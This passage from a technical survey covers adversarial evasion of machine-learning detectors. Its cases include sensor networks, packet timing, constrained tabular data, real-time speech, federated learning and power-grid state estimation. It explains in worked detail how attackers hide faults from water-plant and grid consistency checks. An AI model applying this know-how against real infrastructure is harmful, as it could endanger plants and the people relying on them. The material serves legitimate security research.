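The attacker's chances also depend on whether the false readings reach anything besides the detector. In this experiment the attacker could deceive the detector without affecting the controllers that ran the plant. Zizzo and colleagues describe earlier work in which the attacker lacked this separate access and had to use the same false readings both to carry out the physical attack and to fool the detector. Those researchers found no effective attack, even when the attacker had full knowledge of the detector and of the plant's future behaviour.

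### Reaching a protected sensor through its neighbours

A plant may protect its most important sensor so well that an attacker cannot alter its readings. But if the detector predicts those readings from other sensors, the attacker may still be able to hide a fault in the protected sensor's readings by altering the others.

Suppose the expected reading is the average of two neighbouring sensors, and the alarm sounds if the residual exceeds 3. The protected sensor correctly reports a dangerous 10 while its neighbours both read 6, so the residual is 4 and the alarm sounds. If the attacker raises one neighbour's reading to 8.2, the expected reading becomes 7.1 and the residual falls to 2.9, so the alarm stays silent even though the protected sensor still correctly reports 10.

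*Budgeted Indirect Adversarial Attack on Graph-Based Anomaly Detection in Sensor Networks* (Xaviar and Ardakanian, 2025) tests indirect attacks on two detectors that learn which sensors depend on one another. The attacker could alter up to five sensors, but not the target, and could change each reading by at most a tenth of its range. These rules combine a fixed feature, a limit on how many other features can change, and a norm limit on each change.

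The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of anomalies a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. Averaged over two water systems and a network of air-quality sensors, the attacks lowered F1 by 0.50 for one detector and 0.36 for the other.

Replacing the readings of five randomly chosen sensors with random values lowered F1 by 0.38 for the first detector but only 0.08 for the second. The first detector was therefore fragile even against random changes. For the second, most of the damage from the deliberate attack came from choosing the sensors and readings carefully, even though the random attack could make larger changes.

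Xaviar and Ardakanian conclude that protecting the target sensor is "entirely ineffective" if its neighbours are unprotected. That goes too far, because a simple alarm on the sensor's own reading would still work. Their attack is designed only to change the decision about the target, so it need not avoid alarms at the altered sensors. The attacker in the water treatment experiment had the harder task of avoiding alarms at every monitored sensor.

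They acknowledge that some sensors would be harder to break into than others, and suggest weighing each sensor's influence against that difficulty. A limit of five sensors treats one on a public street and one in a locked control room as equally easy to reach. If difficulty were taken into account, an attacker might prefer six easy sensors to one hard one.

### Changing only when messages arrive

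Some attackers can change only the timing of a reading or message. In *Out of Sync, Out of Sight*, Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Kabachi (2026) study an attacker who controls when a compromised device sends its own packets (the small units into which networks divide data). The packets' contents and order stay the same.

The detector in their experiments divides time into two-second windows. For each connection and window, it calculates the number of packets, their total size, the time they span, and the average and spread of the gaps between them. If the attacker delays a packet from 1.95 seconds to 2.05, it moves into the next window. The first window then has one packet fewer and the second one more, and the other features may change too. A delay of a tenth of a second can therefore change the features a lot, but the attacker cannot set them independently, because a packet removed from one window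 is added to another.

The attack needs no queries to the detector or recordings of normal traffic, but the attacker has to estimate when the windows begin and end. It moves a packet only if the shift is within both the normal variation in that connection's timing and an overall cap.

With a cap of one second, success varied widely between datasets. In one, 85% to 96% of the previously flagged windows during distributed denial-of-service attacks escaped detection, depending on the detector. In another, almost none did during attacks of the same type. The traffic in the first dataset came from slow connections that spread a few packets over many windows, so moving one packet could greatly change a window's features.

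The main success rate can overstate how often the attacker evades detection, because it counts a window as an evasion even if the attacker has moved every packet out of it and left the detector nothing to classify. The packets still arrive in a neighbouring window, where the detector may flag them. Ennaji and colleagues acknowledge that these empty windows account for part of the success on slow connections.

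Larger timing shifts are also easier to detect. In a test on traffic from one type of malware, a separate check for unusual timing missed 92% of the altered traffic when shifts were capped at 0.1 seconds, but only 34% when the cap was one second.

A device that only relays packets has less freedom than their sender, because it can delay a packet but cannot send it before it arrives. Suppose a packet is due at 2.05 seconds, and new time windows start at 2 and 4 seconds. The sender can move the packet into the earlier window by sending it slightly more than 0.05 seconds early. The relay can only move it into the later window, which requires holding it for 1.95 seconds.

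If packets arrive evenly over time, the windows last T seconds and the cap is Δ, which is at most half of T, the shares of packets that can change windows are

sender: 2Δ/T  relay: Δ/T

With two-second windows and a cap of 0.1 seconds, the formula gives shares of 10% for the sender and 5% for the relay. With a cap of one second, it gives 100% and 50%. For the sender, Ennaji and colleagues measured averages of 8.7% with the shorter cap and 78.4% with the longer one. The measured shares should be lower than the formula's because the attack did not move a packet if doing so would have exceeded the connection's normal irregularity.

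## Rules that tie features together

An attacker who moves a packet out of one time window must add it to another. This is an example of a feature constraint, a rule that feature values must obey, singly or together. A record is valid if it obeys all such rules.

| Kind of rule | Example | A value that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Type | the number of open accounts is a whole number | 12.4 accounts |
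| Range | a network port number is between 1 and 65,535 | port −3 |
| One of several categories | a loan runs for 36 or 60 months | 40 months |
| Arithmetic | total debt = mortgage debt + card debt | a higher total with the same parts |
| Logical | only connections that use the TCP protocol have TCP flags | a TCP flag on a connection that uses UDP, another protocol |

Software usually stores a categorical feature, such as a connection's protocol, by giving each category its own column, with a 1 in the column that applies and 0 in the others. An attack designed for images treats these columns as ordinary numbers, so it may produce an impossible connection that is half TCP, or both TCP and UDP.

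*Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) writes these rules as comparisons between arithmetic expressions, joined by "and" and "or". One of its rules for loans requires a term of 36 or 60 months and no more open accounts than total accounts. A rule can also refer to a feature's original value, for example to forbid the feature from falling below it.

*Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* reviewed 53 studies, of which 38 enforced types, ranges or formats, but only 28 enforced relations between features. Relations are harder to enforce because correcting one field may break a rule that involves another.

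The reason a rule holds also matters. If the lender's software calculates total debt, a borrower cannot submit a different total, but if the borrower types in all three figures, an inconsistent record can reach the lender and is a real attack unless somebody checks the sum.

### The three-feature detector with a rule

The three-feature detector has weights 3, −1 and −2, and the attacker's input scores 4. Each feature can move by at most 1. Suppose feature 1 is now the sum of features 2 and 3, as total debt is the sum of its parts. Any valid change must then satisfy

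δ₁ = δ₂ + δ₃

Without this rule, the best attack was (−1, +1, +1), which lowered the score to −2. The rule makes that attack invalid because it raises the parts by a total of 2 but lowers their recorded sum by 1.

To find the best valid attack, replace δ₁ in the score with δ₂ + δ₃:

change in score = 3(δ₂ + δ₃) − δ₂ − 2δ₃ = 2δ₂ + δ₃

Feature 2 has a weight of −1, so the attacker previously wanted to raise it. Now lowering it is better, because lowering feature 2 by 1 adds 1 to the score but also lowers feature 1 by 1, which subtracts 3. Lowering feature 3 as well would push feature 1 past its limit, so the best valid change is (−1, −1, 0). This lowers the score only from 4 to 2, and the detector still flags the input.

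This rule cut the largest possible reduction from 6 to 2. A rule that features 2 and 3 must change by the same amount would have left it at 6, because (−1, +1, +1) would still have been valid. How much a rule hurts the attacker depends on whether it removes the changes that the model is weak against.

The protection also depends on the size limit. If each feature could move by 2, the valid change (−2, −2, 0) would lower the score to 0 and evade the detector. Without the rule, a limit of two thirds was enough to evade it.

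### Repairing, penalising and staying valid

An attacker can ignore the rules during the attack and repair the result afterwards, usually by moving it to the nearest valid point. For (−1, +1, +1), the nearest change that obeys the rule is (0, 0, 0), so the repair gives back the original input, with its score of 4. Raising the limit to 2 doesn't help, because the repair also turns (−2, +2, +2) into (0, 0, 0). A researcher who used only this method would conclude that the detector was safe at a limit of 2, although (−2, −2, 0) evades it.

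Another repair is to keep the new values of features 2 and 3 and recalculate their sum. The change becomes (+2, +1, +1), which exceeds the size limit and raises the score to 7.

The attacker can instead penalise violations during the search, minimising the score plus a penalty for each unit by which feature 1 differs from the required sum. The result depends on the size of the penalty.

| Penalty per unit | Change with the lowest total | Score | Valid? |
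|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (−1, +1, +1) | −2 | no, off by 3 |
| 1.5 | (−1, −1, +1) | 0 | no, off by 1 |
| 2.5 | (−1, −1, 0) | 2 | yes |

If the penalty is low, an attacker gains more from breaking the rule than the penalty takes away. A high penalty solves this small problem exactly, but with a neural network it can cause the search to mostly satisfy the rules and make little progress against the model.

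The third approach is to consider only valid records. In the example, the attacker chooses the changes to features 2 and 3 and calculates the change to feature 1, so every candidate obeys the rule. This works well when a formula gives one field in terms of others. Logical rules are harder to handle this way because they can split the valid records into separate regions. In *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints*, Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2021) tried enforcing their rules at every step, but found that the valid records around some inputs formed "archipelagos", which confined the attack to a small region. They repaired the records at the end instead.

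### Gradients first, then search

The 2024 attack by Simonetto and colleagues combines these approaches. It builds on CPGD, a version of PGD that turns each rule into a penalty. The penalty is zero if the record obeys the rule and otherwise measures how far the record is from obeying it. In the loan rule above, the penalty for conditions joined by "or" is the smaller of the two violations, and the penalty for conditions joined by "and" is their sum. A 40-month loan with 12 open accounts out of a total of 10 is 4 months from the nearest permitted term and has 2 open accounts too many, so its penalty is 6.

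CPGD rarely succeeded. The improved version, CAPGD, makes four changes:

- After each step it overwrites any field that has a formula, such as the monthly installment, because a gradient step almost never lands exactly on an equality.
- It begins with large steps and halves them when progress stalls.
- It carries part of each step over into the next.
- It starts once from the original record and once from a random point nearby, in case invalid records surround the original.

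Fixing the installment can still break another rule, so CAPGD keeps the penalties too.

A second attack, CAA, runs CAPGD first, then tries a slower method, MOEVA, on the records where CAPGD failed. MOEVA is a genetic algorithm. It keeps a population of altered records, combines and mutates them, and favours those that come closest to fooling the model, obeying the rules and staying near the original.

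The researchers tested the attacks on five kinds of neural network and four datasets. They attacked only records from the class that matters most, such as phishing addresses or rejected loans, and counted any invalid result as a failed attack. The table shows the accuracy of one network, TabNet, under each attack.

| Data | No attack | CPGD | CAPGD | MOEVA | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing addresses | 93.4% | 88.5% | 19.3% | 17.5% | 11.0% |
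| Loans | 67.4% | 67.4% | 6.3% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Botnet traffic | 96.1% | 96.1% | 96.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Intensive-care patients | 79.7% | 76.0% | 10.2% | 13.9% | 5.3% |

The botnet data has 360 rules relating its features, far more than the phishing data's 14. MOEVA found a valid evasive version of every botnet record it attacked against TabNet, which would seem immune on this data if tested only with the gradient attacks.

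MOEVA can also fail if it stops too early. Another network, RLN, classified 94.0% of the botnet records correctly under the standard search, but none when the search ran for ten times as many iterations. Two of the five networks resisted even the longer search, which is better evidence of robustness than resisting CAPGD, though a different search might still succeed.

### Finding the rules in the data

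All of these attacks need a set of rules. Most of the studies that enforced relations explicitly used rules written by hand, but a few methods extract the rules from genuine records.

Sheatsley and colleagues used an algorithm by Leslie Valiant that starts with every possible rule of a certain form and deletes each one that a genuine record breaks. Suppose the data contains TCP connections for the services SSH and DNS, and UDP connections for DNS and NTP. Under the surviving rules, SSH requires TCP, NTP requires UDP, and DNS can use either. To handle continuous features, the researchers first grouped their values into ranges. They obtained 5,330 rules for a network-intrusion dataset with 11 features and 1,995 for a phishing dataset with 10.

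They then ran PGD and gave its invalid outputs to a logic solver, a program that looks for values that satisfy every statement in a set of logical statements. The solver could change at most 20% of the features, which is two in either dataset. Without this cap, the solver might undo the attack, as the repair did in the three-feature example.

*CaFA*, from 2025, follows a similar plan. According to *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, it mines the data for "denial constraints", which are lists of conditions that cannot all hold together. It runs a version of PGD and uses a logic solver to make the result consistent with these constraints, while limiting how many features change. In *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) used it to produce valid attacks on tables of income, phishing and bank-marketing data, and used other attacks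 for images.

Nishad and colleagues look for arithmetic rules instead. Take three borrowers, with debts in thousands:

| Total debt | Mortgage debt | Card debt |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 7 | 4 | 3 |
| 9 | 3 | 6 |

Multiplying the first column by 1 and the other two by −1, then adding across each row, always gives 0. The multipliers (1, −1, −1) are therefore in the null space of the data, and they express the rule that total debt equals the sum of its parts. A program can find such multipliers without information about what the columns mean. Real measurements contain noise, so the researchers accept a result slightly above the average for normal records.

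As it runs, the attack raises the penalty for any rule that the altered record still breaks. The table gives the share of records for which each attack produced a valid, misclassified version. Every attack had the same size limit and 300 iterations.

| Data | Source of the rules | Nishad and colleagues | MOEVA | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | known | 45.2% | 19.4% | 0.0% |
| Network intrusion | known | 83.8% | 63.4% | 2.2% |
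| Medical-device traffic | known and learned | 97.8% | 95.2% | 12.6% |
| Water treatment (SWaT) | learned | 91.2% | 89.0% | 32.8% |
| Water distribution (WADI) | learned | 25.6% | 3.8% | 1.0% |

On loans, MOEVA overtook the new attack, 69.4% to 56.6%, when it had a larger population and more iterations, so the new attack's main advantage is speed.

The researchers also looked for a single change that would work on many records at once. It succeeded on 58.3% of the network-intrusion records but only 2.9% of the loans. The installment formula is probably part of the reason. At 1% interest a month, borrowing an extra 100 raises the monthly installment by 3.32 on a 36-month loan but by 2.22 on a 60-month loan, so a change that keeps one loan valid can make another invalid.

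### Do the rules make models robust?

Two studies led by Ryan Sheatsley seem to reach opposite conclusions about whether constraints make a domain robust. The 2020 study concluded that they do not appear to, and the 2021 study concluded that they add robustness. The studies used different attacks and counted success differently.

In 2020, Sheatsley and colleagues built an attack that follows the rules of network protocols. At each step, it picks the feature with the most influence on the model and checks whether the connection's protocol allows the new value. If not, it switches the protocol and sets any features that no longer apply to zero. The attack made the models label more than 95% of malicious connections as benign. In one run, it changed an average of about four of the 123 feature columns.

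These connections obeyed the protocol rules but might no longer have done any harm. The attack often changed the service to IRC, a chat system, because the IRC connections in the training data were mostly benign. Flooding a chat service will not bring down a web server. The researchers acknowledged that replaying the attacks to check them would be difficult, especially with such old data.

They therefore ran a separate experiment in which the attacker could not change randomly chosen sets of features, which stood for whatever an attack needs to keep. They used 317 malicious connections that the model classified with high confidence. The attack's success rate began to fall when the attacker controlled about 12 of the 41 original features, and it was slightly under 50% with five. That rate is an average over many random sets, so we can't infer from it what a particular attacker could do with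 five particular features. Still, restricting the attacker to a few features was often not enough to protect this model.

The 2021 figures mostly describe PGD, an image attack. Up to 82% of its outputs broke the learned rules, which shows how badly it suits this data but not how the model would respond to a valid attack.

The other main result is that enforcing the rules restored 34% of the model's accuracy on phishing data. Part of this gain is a real effect of the rules on this attack, since some of the repaired records no longer fooled the model. But the solver failed to repair about 40% of PGD's phishing examples, and the researchers counted every failure as a correct classification. If the solver fails on 40 out of 100 attacks, the measured accuracy is at least 40%, even if the model misclassifies all 60 valid records.

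A better attack can overcome much of this obstacle. In the same study, Sheatsley and colleagues also tested a method that changes only the most influential feature at each step. After ten steps, at most 10% of its outputs were invalid, compared with nearly 60% for PGD, and the solver could repair almost all of the invalid ones. Both methods faced the same rules, so PGD's high failure rate was partly due to how PGD works.

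The studies are therefore compatible. Rules reduce what an attacker can do, sometimes by a lot. To estimate how much, researchers need to search thoroughly for successful attacks among valid records, because the failure of an attack that ignores the rules does not measure this reduction.

### Results when the attack has to be valid

Two benchmarks from 2026 show how much a model's apparent robustness can depend on how researchers handle invalid records. In *FraudBench*, Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026) ran the same attack on the same models in three ways: ignoring the rules, discarding invalid results afterwards, and enforcing the rules during the attack.

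On loan data, an attack that ignored the rules and then discarded invalid results left an average of 3.7 valid records that changed the model's decision, from a test set of about 26,800. An attack that enforced the rules as it ran produced 2,832.3, with the same limit on the size of changes. The second attack could also change only the fields that a borrower controls, which should have made success harder. Attacks that ignore the rules almost always break the installment formula, and filtering discards the invalid records without looking for valid alternatives.

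On a dataset of online card payments, enforcing the rules also increased the number of valid attacks, but few remained once the attacker could change only the fields under their control. A researcher who applied both limits together might wrongly attribute the low number to the rules.

In *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) tested a network-intrusion detector that was 99.74% accurate on ordinary traffic. It used two numerical features and two categorical ones, the protocol and the state of the connection. Their software changed 1,000 connections and did not count any unrealistic results.

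| Attack | Decisions changed | After the discount |
|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump, ignoring the rules | 81.8% | 0.12% |
| HopSkipJump, repaired afterwards | 42.9% | 42.9% |
| A2PM, designed for tables | 89.2% | 89.2% |

A2PM, an attack designed for tables, changed most of the detector's decisions with realistic values, which shows that the detector was weak. HopSkipJump, which was designed for images, also made the detector look weak, but it put values as high as 247,739 in columns that should contain only 0 or 1. If HopSkipJump had been the only attack tested, discounting those results would have made the detector look almost perfect.

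The software also combines its results into a robustness score from 0 to 100. In the worst case, the detector scored 73 against attacks that ignored the rules and 13 against attacks that respected them. The researchers warn that a user could mistake the higher score for real robustness. But their checks don't cover relations between features, so some records that passed may still describe impossible connections.

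### When a learned rule is wrong

A rule learned from data may hold only for that data. If an unusual but legitimate combination never appears, Valiant's algorithm does not delete the rule that forbids it. When Sheatsley and colleagues learned rules from training records and applied them to genuine test records, 1.7% of the network connections and 0.45% of the phishing records broke at least one rule. These rates are low compared with PGD's, but an attacker is likely to look for unusual records, where false rules distort a test's results most.

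The researchers could make their rules stricter or looser, and chose the loosest setting to give the attacker as much freedom as possible. At the strictest setting, the rules would accept only the records the algorithm learned them from. A model tested under those rules would appear nearly impossible to attack, because the attacker could submit nothing new.

Even the loose rules included habits of past attackers. One rule was that connections to a particular service with a certain kind of error were spread across many destinations. This pattern appeared almost exclusively in probes, in which an attacker scans a network to see what is running. The protocol doesn't require it, and an attacker could scan differently.

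Learned rules can also be too loose. Some attacks train a generative model on genuine records and rely on it to learn the relations between features. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* cites research in which up to 99% of the records from such models broke the rules. The null-space rule also lets some invalid records through, because it sets only an upper limit on the result. In the debt example, a record with a total of 0, a mortgage of 3 and card debt of 2 would pass, because the result is −5.

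A more basic problem with the null-space rule for the water plants is that Nishad and colleagues learned it only from normal operation. On test data, the average result was about 0.01 for normal readings, but 0.17 for anomalous readings at the treatment plant and 0.23 at the distribution plant. Those anomalous readings came from real equipment, so they were possible even though they broke the rule. The success rates of 91.2% and 25.6% therefore apply to an attacker whose readings must resemble normal operation by this measure, which is a stricter requirement than being possible.

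## When the attacker sees only part of the input

An attacker who cannot see all the features will find it hard to obey rules that tie them together. For example, someone who alters one meter at a junction needs to know the other meters' readings to keep the flows balanced. Seeing the input, knowing the model and controlling the input are separate abilities, and an attacker can lack any one of them while having the other two.

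| Case | Knows the model | Sees the whole input | Can change all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A spammer tries out images on a filter whose workings are secret | no | yes | yes |
| Someone with a copy of a speech recogniser prepares noise to play over whatever a speaker says next | yes | no | yes |
| An intruder at a water plant has a copy of the detector and can read every sensor, but can alter only three | yes | yes | no |

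The terms "white-box" and "black-box" describe only how much the attacker knows about the model. An input is partly observable if the attacker can see only part of it, which is different from the defender's check detecting only part of a change.

### Hearing the past, changing the future

A voice assistant processes a command as somebody speaks it. An attacker who wants to disrupt the command with noise has heard only the words spoken so far and can add noise only to the words still to come. *Real-Time Adversarial Attacks* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2019) describes the resulting trade-off, in which the attacker can alter less of the command the longer they wait to hear it. Automated trading involves the same trade-off, because an attacker may be able to move future prices but not past ones.

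Seeing only part of the input would hardly hinder an attacker against the three-feature detector. Its score is linear, so lowering feature 1 and raising the other two is the best direction for every input. Seeing the whole input matters when the best change for one input would be wrong for another.

Suppose a detector adds up the readings from a three-second signal and flags the signal if the total is above −3 and below 3. Two malicious signals are equally likely, one with a total of 1 and the other with a total of −1, and the reading from the first second is enough to tell which is under way. The attacker can add or subtract up to 1 each second.

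An attacker who knows the signal needs a change of only 2, upwards for the first signal (1 + 2 = 3) and downwards for the second (−1 − 2 = −3). A fixed change that works for both must be at least 4, since −1 + 4 = 3. Three seconds allow a change of only 3, so an attacker who decides in advance has to guess which signal will occur.

| The attacker decides after | Largest change still possible | Chance of evading |
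|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 3 | 50% |
| 1 second | 2 | 100% |
| 2 seconds | 1 | 0% |

Waiting one second doubles the chance of success, but waiting another second makes success impossible. If the first second pointed to the right signal only 80% of the time, the best chance of success would be 80%.

### Learning when to act

Write x₁, x₂, … for the parts of the signal in order and rₜ for the change at time t. If the attacker needs a delay of d to compute and play a sound, each change can depend only on what came before that delay:

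rₜ = g(x₁, …, xₜ₋d₋₁)

The function g is the attacker's policy. Gong and colleagues treat finding it as a decision problem in which the attacker makes a series of choices and gets a reward at the end. The reward is 1 if the model's answer has changed, minus a penalty for how noticeable the noise is.

Because the reward comes only at the end, it is hard to tell which choices led to it. Gong and colleagues therefore trained their policy by imitation. They ran an ordinary attack with access to each full recording, then trained a neural network to predict that attack's choices from the part of the recording played so far.

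The attack targeted a recogniser for ten spoken commands, such as "stop" and "left", in one-second recordings. It added five 0.01-second bursts of noise, and the policy decided only when to play them. The researchers had no access to the recogniser's workings but could query it without limit while preparing the attack.

With the loudest noise, the policy changed the recogniser's answer for 43.5% of recordings, compared with 90.5% for the attack that had access to the whole recording. In one recording, the policy's estimate of the best timing stabilised only halfway through the word, after three of the five bursts had been played.

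The gap between 43.5% and 90.5% probably overstates how much the missing part of the recording matters. On average, the policy's bursts were 0.1135 seconds away from those of the attack that had access to the whole recording. When the network was also given the whole recording before placing its bursts, it was still off by 0.1091 seconds. Most of the timing error therefore came from imperfect imitation, and a better policy might succeed more often with the same information. However, the researchers mixed the noise into the recordings digitally. Playing it across a room would distort it and might lower the success rate.

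### Predicting the rest, or doing without it

Later attacks on speech recognition try to predict what the attacker has not yet heard. *Real-Time Neural Voice Camouflage* (Chiquier, Mao and Vondrick, 2021) describes a system meant to protect conversations from automated eavesdropping. The system forecasts which noise will work best on the upcoming speech. Measured by word error rate, it disrupted a recogniser 3.9 times as much as the comparison methods did.

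*Hearing the Unspoken* (2026) describes an attack that uses a language model to predict the speaker's next words. Using the predicted words improved the attack's results by up to 20 percentage points over using the sound alone. The system takes 0.6 seconds on average to produce three seconds of noise, which is fast enough for live speech. The paper also notes that once the attacker starts playing noise, it drowns out the speech the attacker is trying to hear.

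*GhostPrefix* (2026) instead uses one fixed sound, played before the speech and meant to work whatever the speaker says. This is a universal attack, which the attacker prepares in advance for many inputs.

Even an attacker who can see the whole input may not have time to compute an attack from it. Guesmi, Khasawneh and colleagues (2022) note in *ROOM* that universal attacks need no computing time when the input arrives but succeed less often, while attacks fitted to one input are often too slow. They combined the two by preparing a pattern in advance and adjusting it to each image. With full knowledge of the model, this fooled a classifier on more than 60% of CIFAR-10 photographs at 200 images a second. On the larger ImageNet photographs, it reached 60% at only 16 images a second.

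Some attackers see each input in full but don't know what will come after it. If they can risk only a few attacks before somebody notices, they have to decide whether to use one now or wait for an easier target. *Online Adversarial Attacks* (Mladenovic, Bose and colleagues, 2021) compares this to an employer who interviews applicants in random order and must accept or reject each one on the spot. Under the paper's strategy, the attacker lets the first part of the stream pass to learn what an easy target looks like, then attacks later inputs that compare well with the easiest of those. In a long stream, an attacker with two attempts can expect to do at least 42.7% of the damage possible for someone who saw the whole stream in advance, and one with four attempts at least 47.7%. The guarantee assumes that inputs arrive in random order, which is rarely true of sensor readings.

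*INTARG* (Kirman Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar choice on forecasts of household electricity use. The attacker saw only recent readings and altered fewer than 10% of time steps, choosing those where the forecaster gave an unusually wide range of likely values. Errors at these steps were up to 2.42 times as large as under an attack that ignored the range. The paper describes a wide range as a sign of high confidence, but also explains that ranges widen when demand is volatile. The forecaster would probably have made larger errors at such moments even without an attack, and the comparison does not subtract those errors.

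### A guarantee for models with a short memory

Many streaming models use a sliding window, which means that each prediction depends only on the latest w items. Kumar, Sadasivan and Feizi (2023), in *Provable Robustness for Streaming Models with a Sliding Window*, proved a limit on how much an attacker can harm such a model. The defender has to add random noise to every item before the model receives it, and the attacker's changes must have an average size of at most ε over the whole stream. The guarantee is then

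drop in average accuracy ≤ w × ψ(ε)

Here ψ(ε) measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how far a change of size ε can shift the distribution of the noisy item. If the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ and changes are measured by the L2 norm, ψ(ε) = erf(ε / (2√2σ)), where erf is the error function. If ε is a tenth of σ, ψ(ε) is about 0.04.

| Window length w | Largest possible drop in average accuracy |
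|---|---|
| 2 items | 8 percentage points |
| 10 items | 40 percentage points |
| 25 items | almost 100 percentage points, so no useful guarantee |

The window length matters because an altered item stays in the window for w predictions and may corrupt all of them. For each prediction, the proof adds up the largest effect that each item in the window could have. Over the whole stream, each item is counted at most w times. Since ψ rises more and more slowly as changes grow, the total is largest when the attacker spreads the changes evenly, so the formula uses only their average size.

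The proof covers any set of changes within the average limit, including changes by an attacker who knows the model and has seen the whole stream in advance. A defender therefore doesn't have to guess how much the attacker can see.

Kumar and colleagues tested models that recognise spoken digits and models that recognise activities, such as walking or sitting, from motion sensors. Both used a window of two items, each a quarter of a second of sound or five seconds of motion readings. Accuracy under attack stayed above the guaranteed level, and shorter windows gave better guarantees. More noise also strengthens the guarantee but makes ordinary inputs harder to recognise. For the motion sensors, the noise had a standard deviation 4 to 10 times that of the readings.

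The guarantee also covers a stronger attacker, who can alter the same item differently in each window that contains it. Attacks of this kind brought accuracy closer to the guaranteed minimum. *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) explains that such changes can be physically impossible, because a sensor produces only one reading for each moment. To make them, an attacker would need access to the windows after the system has assembled them.

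An attack can cause a dangerous error while barely lowering average accuracy. Kumar and colleagues mention an attacker who waits until a self-driving car approaches a stop sign. If each prediction uses a window of two items, altering one item can spoil at most two predictions. Out of 10,000 predictions, that lowers average accuracy by at most 0.02 percentage points, even if one of the spoiled predictions concerned the stop sign. *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* (2026) demonstrates an attack of this kind on one recording from a particle accelerator's sensors. A small change to a short stretch of the recording altered the sliding-window classifier's answers there, and the rest of the recording was left unchanged.

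### When other organisations hold the rest

The part of the input an attacker cannot see may belong to someone else. *Hijack Vertical Federated Learning Models As One Party* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that knows a customer's savings and loans, and a finance company that knows the same customer's investments. In vertical federated learning, the two train a joint model without showing each other their data. Each runs its own part of the model and sends the resulting numbers to a coordinator, which combines them into a prediction.

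A dishonest finance company that wants a loan approved sees and controls only its own features. It needs values that lead to approval whatever the bank's records contain, much as the fixed change in the earlier example had to work for both signals. Pang, Yuan and colleagues call such values an adversarial dominating input in *ADI* (2022).

The three-feature detector shows how an attacker can succeed without seeing the whole input. Its score, including the added constant of 1, is 3x₁ − x₂ − 2x₃ + 1. Suppose another company supplies feature 1, which is never above 5 and so adds at most 15 to the score. If the attacker supplies 1 for feature 2 and 8 for feature 3, the score is at most 15 − 1 − 16 + 1 = −1, so the detector lets the input through whatever the other company supplies.

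Pang and colleagues proved that dominating inputs exist in two common types of joint model. In their experiments, they split the features of several datasets between two participants and kept the attacker's changes within each feature's normal variation. The attacker saw the joint predictions but not the other participant's part of the model. They counted an input as dominating if it produced the attacker's chosen answer when combined with at least 95% of the other participant's test records.

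In the main version, the attacker also had a small sample of the other participant's records, obtained through a few cooperating customers. For the handwritten digits, this sample held about 20 records. In another version, the attacker knew only the range of the other participant's values. The table gives the share of the attacker's records that were dominating.

| Data | Before any change | Attack with sample records | Attack knowing only ranges |
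|---|---|---|---|
| Credit-card customers | 25.0% | 54.1% | 54.0% |
| Vehicle outlines | 0.9% | 87.1% | 57.2% |
| Handwritten digits, half an image each | 0.9% | 33.9% | 15.5% |
| Web images and their text | 0.0% | 40.0% | 14.9% |
| Small photographs, half an image each | 2.6% | 91.3% | 69.3% |

A few sample records more than doubled the success rate on the digits and the web images but made no difference on the credit data. The credit result is also less impressive than it looks, because random values from the attacker's normal range were dominating 52.7% of the time. That model has only two possible answers, and even an unaltered record from the attacker's side produced the same answer for an average of 82.4% of the other participant's records.

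"Whatever the others supply" is also only approximately true. When Pang and colleagues raised the threshold from 95% to 99%, success on the digits fell from 33.9% to 4.9%. Still, designing an input for many possible partners helped a lot. Ordinary adversarial examples, each made to work with one particular record from the other participant, dominated only 3.4% of the time on average, compared with 58.8% for inputs that an attacker with full knowledge of the model designed to dominate.

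One participant's data may sometimes rightly decide the outcome, as a recent bankruptcy might for a loan application. This is risky because the other participants cannot see the data, so they cannot tell whether it is true. A participant may also have a financial reason to cheat, because such systems often pay each organisation according to how much its data contributed to the prediction.

Qiu and colleagues report that an attacker with only 10% of the features succeeded nearly 90% of the time against a model with two possible answers. But the attacker had also tampered with training to make the model more sensitive to the attacker's features, so the result doesn't show what an evasion attack alone could do.

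Few studies from 2025 and 2026 deal with participants who cheat only after training. *Is the Trigger Essential?* (2026) describes a participant who follows the rules during training and later sends the coordinator false numbers to force a chosen answer. *VTarbel* (2025) considers an attacker who knows very little about the system and faces a defender who screens the incoming numbers for anomalies.

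*On the Inference (In-)Security of Vertical Federated Learning* (2025) proposes audits, in which the organisation that receives the predictions checks as many of its partner's results as it can without slowing the system down. If it checked a random 5% of the results, it would miss a single false one 95% of the time, but it would miss all of 100 false ones only 0.6% of the time. An audit that only repeated the partner's calculation would not detect false data that the partner had entered at the start.

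## Sensor changes that a consistency check cannot see

Power grids and factories usually have more sensors than they need, so comparing the readings often exposes a false one. However, the comparison cannot detect changes that keep the readings consistent with each other, and an attacker who controls the right sensors can make only those changes.

### Three meters and two flows

The power junction described at the start of the report has one incoming line and two outgoing lines, which carry flows x₁ and x₂. Meter 1 reads x₁, meter 2 reads x₂, and meter 3, on the incoming line, reads x₁ + x₂. If the true flows are 6 and 4 megawatts, the meters should read 6, 4 and 10.

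The general form of such a system is

z = Hx + e

Here z is the list of readings, x is the list of unknown quantities (the state) and e is the meters' noise. H has one row for each meter, in this case (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The estimate x̂ is the state that best fits the readings. The residual is z − Hx̂, and a large residual sets off the alarm.

If an attacker makes meter 1 read 7, no pair of flows fits the readings 7, 4 and 10, and the alarm sounds. But if the attacker also makes meter 3 read 11, flows of 7 and 4 fit all three readings, so the alarm stays silent and the operator overestimates the flow at meter 1 by one megawatt.

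Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, the full version of a 2009 paper, proved that this works in general. Suppose the attacker adds a list of changes a to the readings, and a = Hc for some list c. If all the meters are equally accurate, the estimate is

x̂ = (HᵀH)⁻¹Hᵀz

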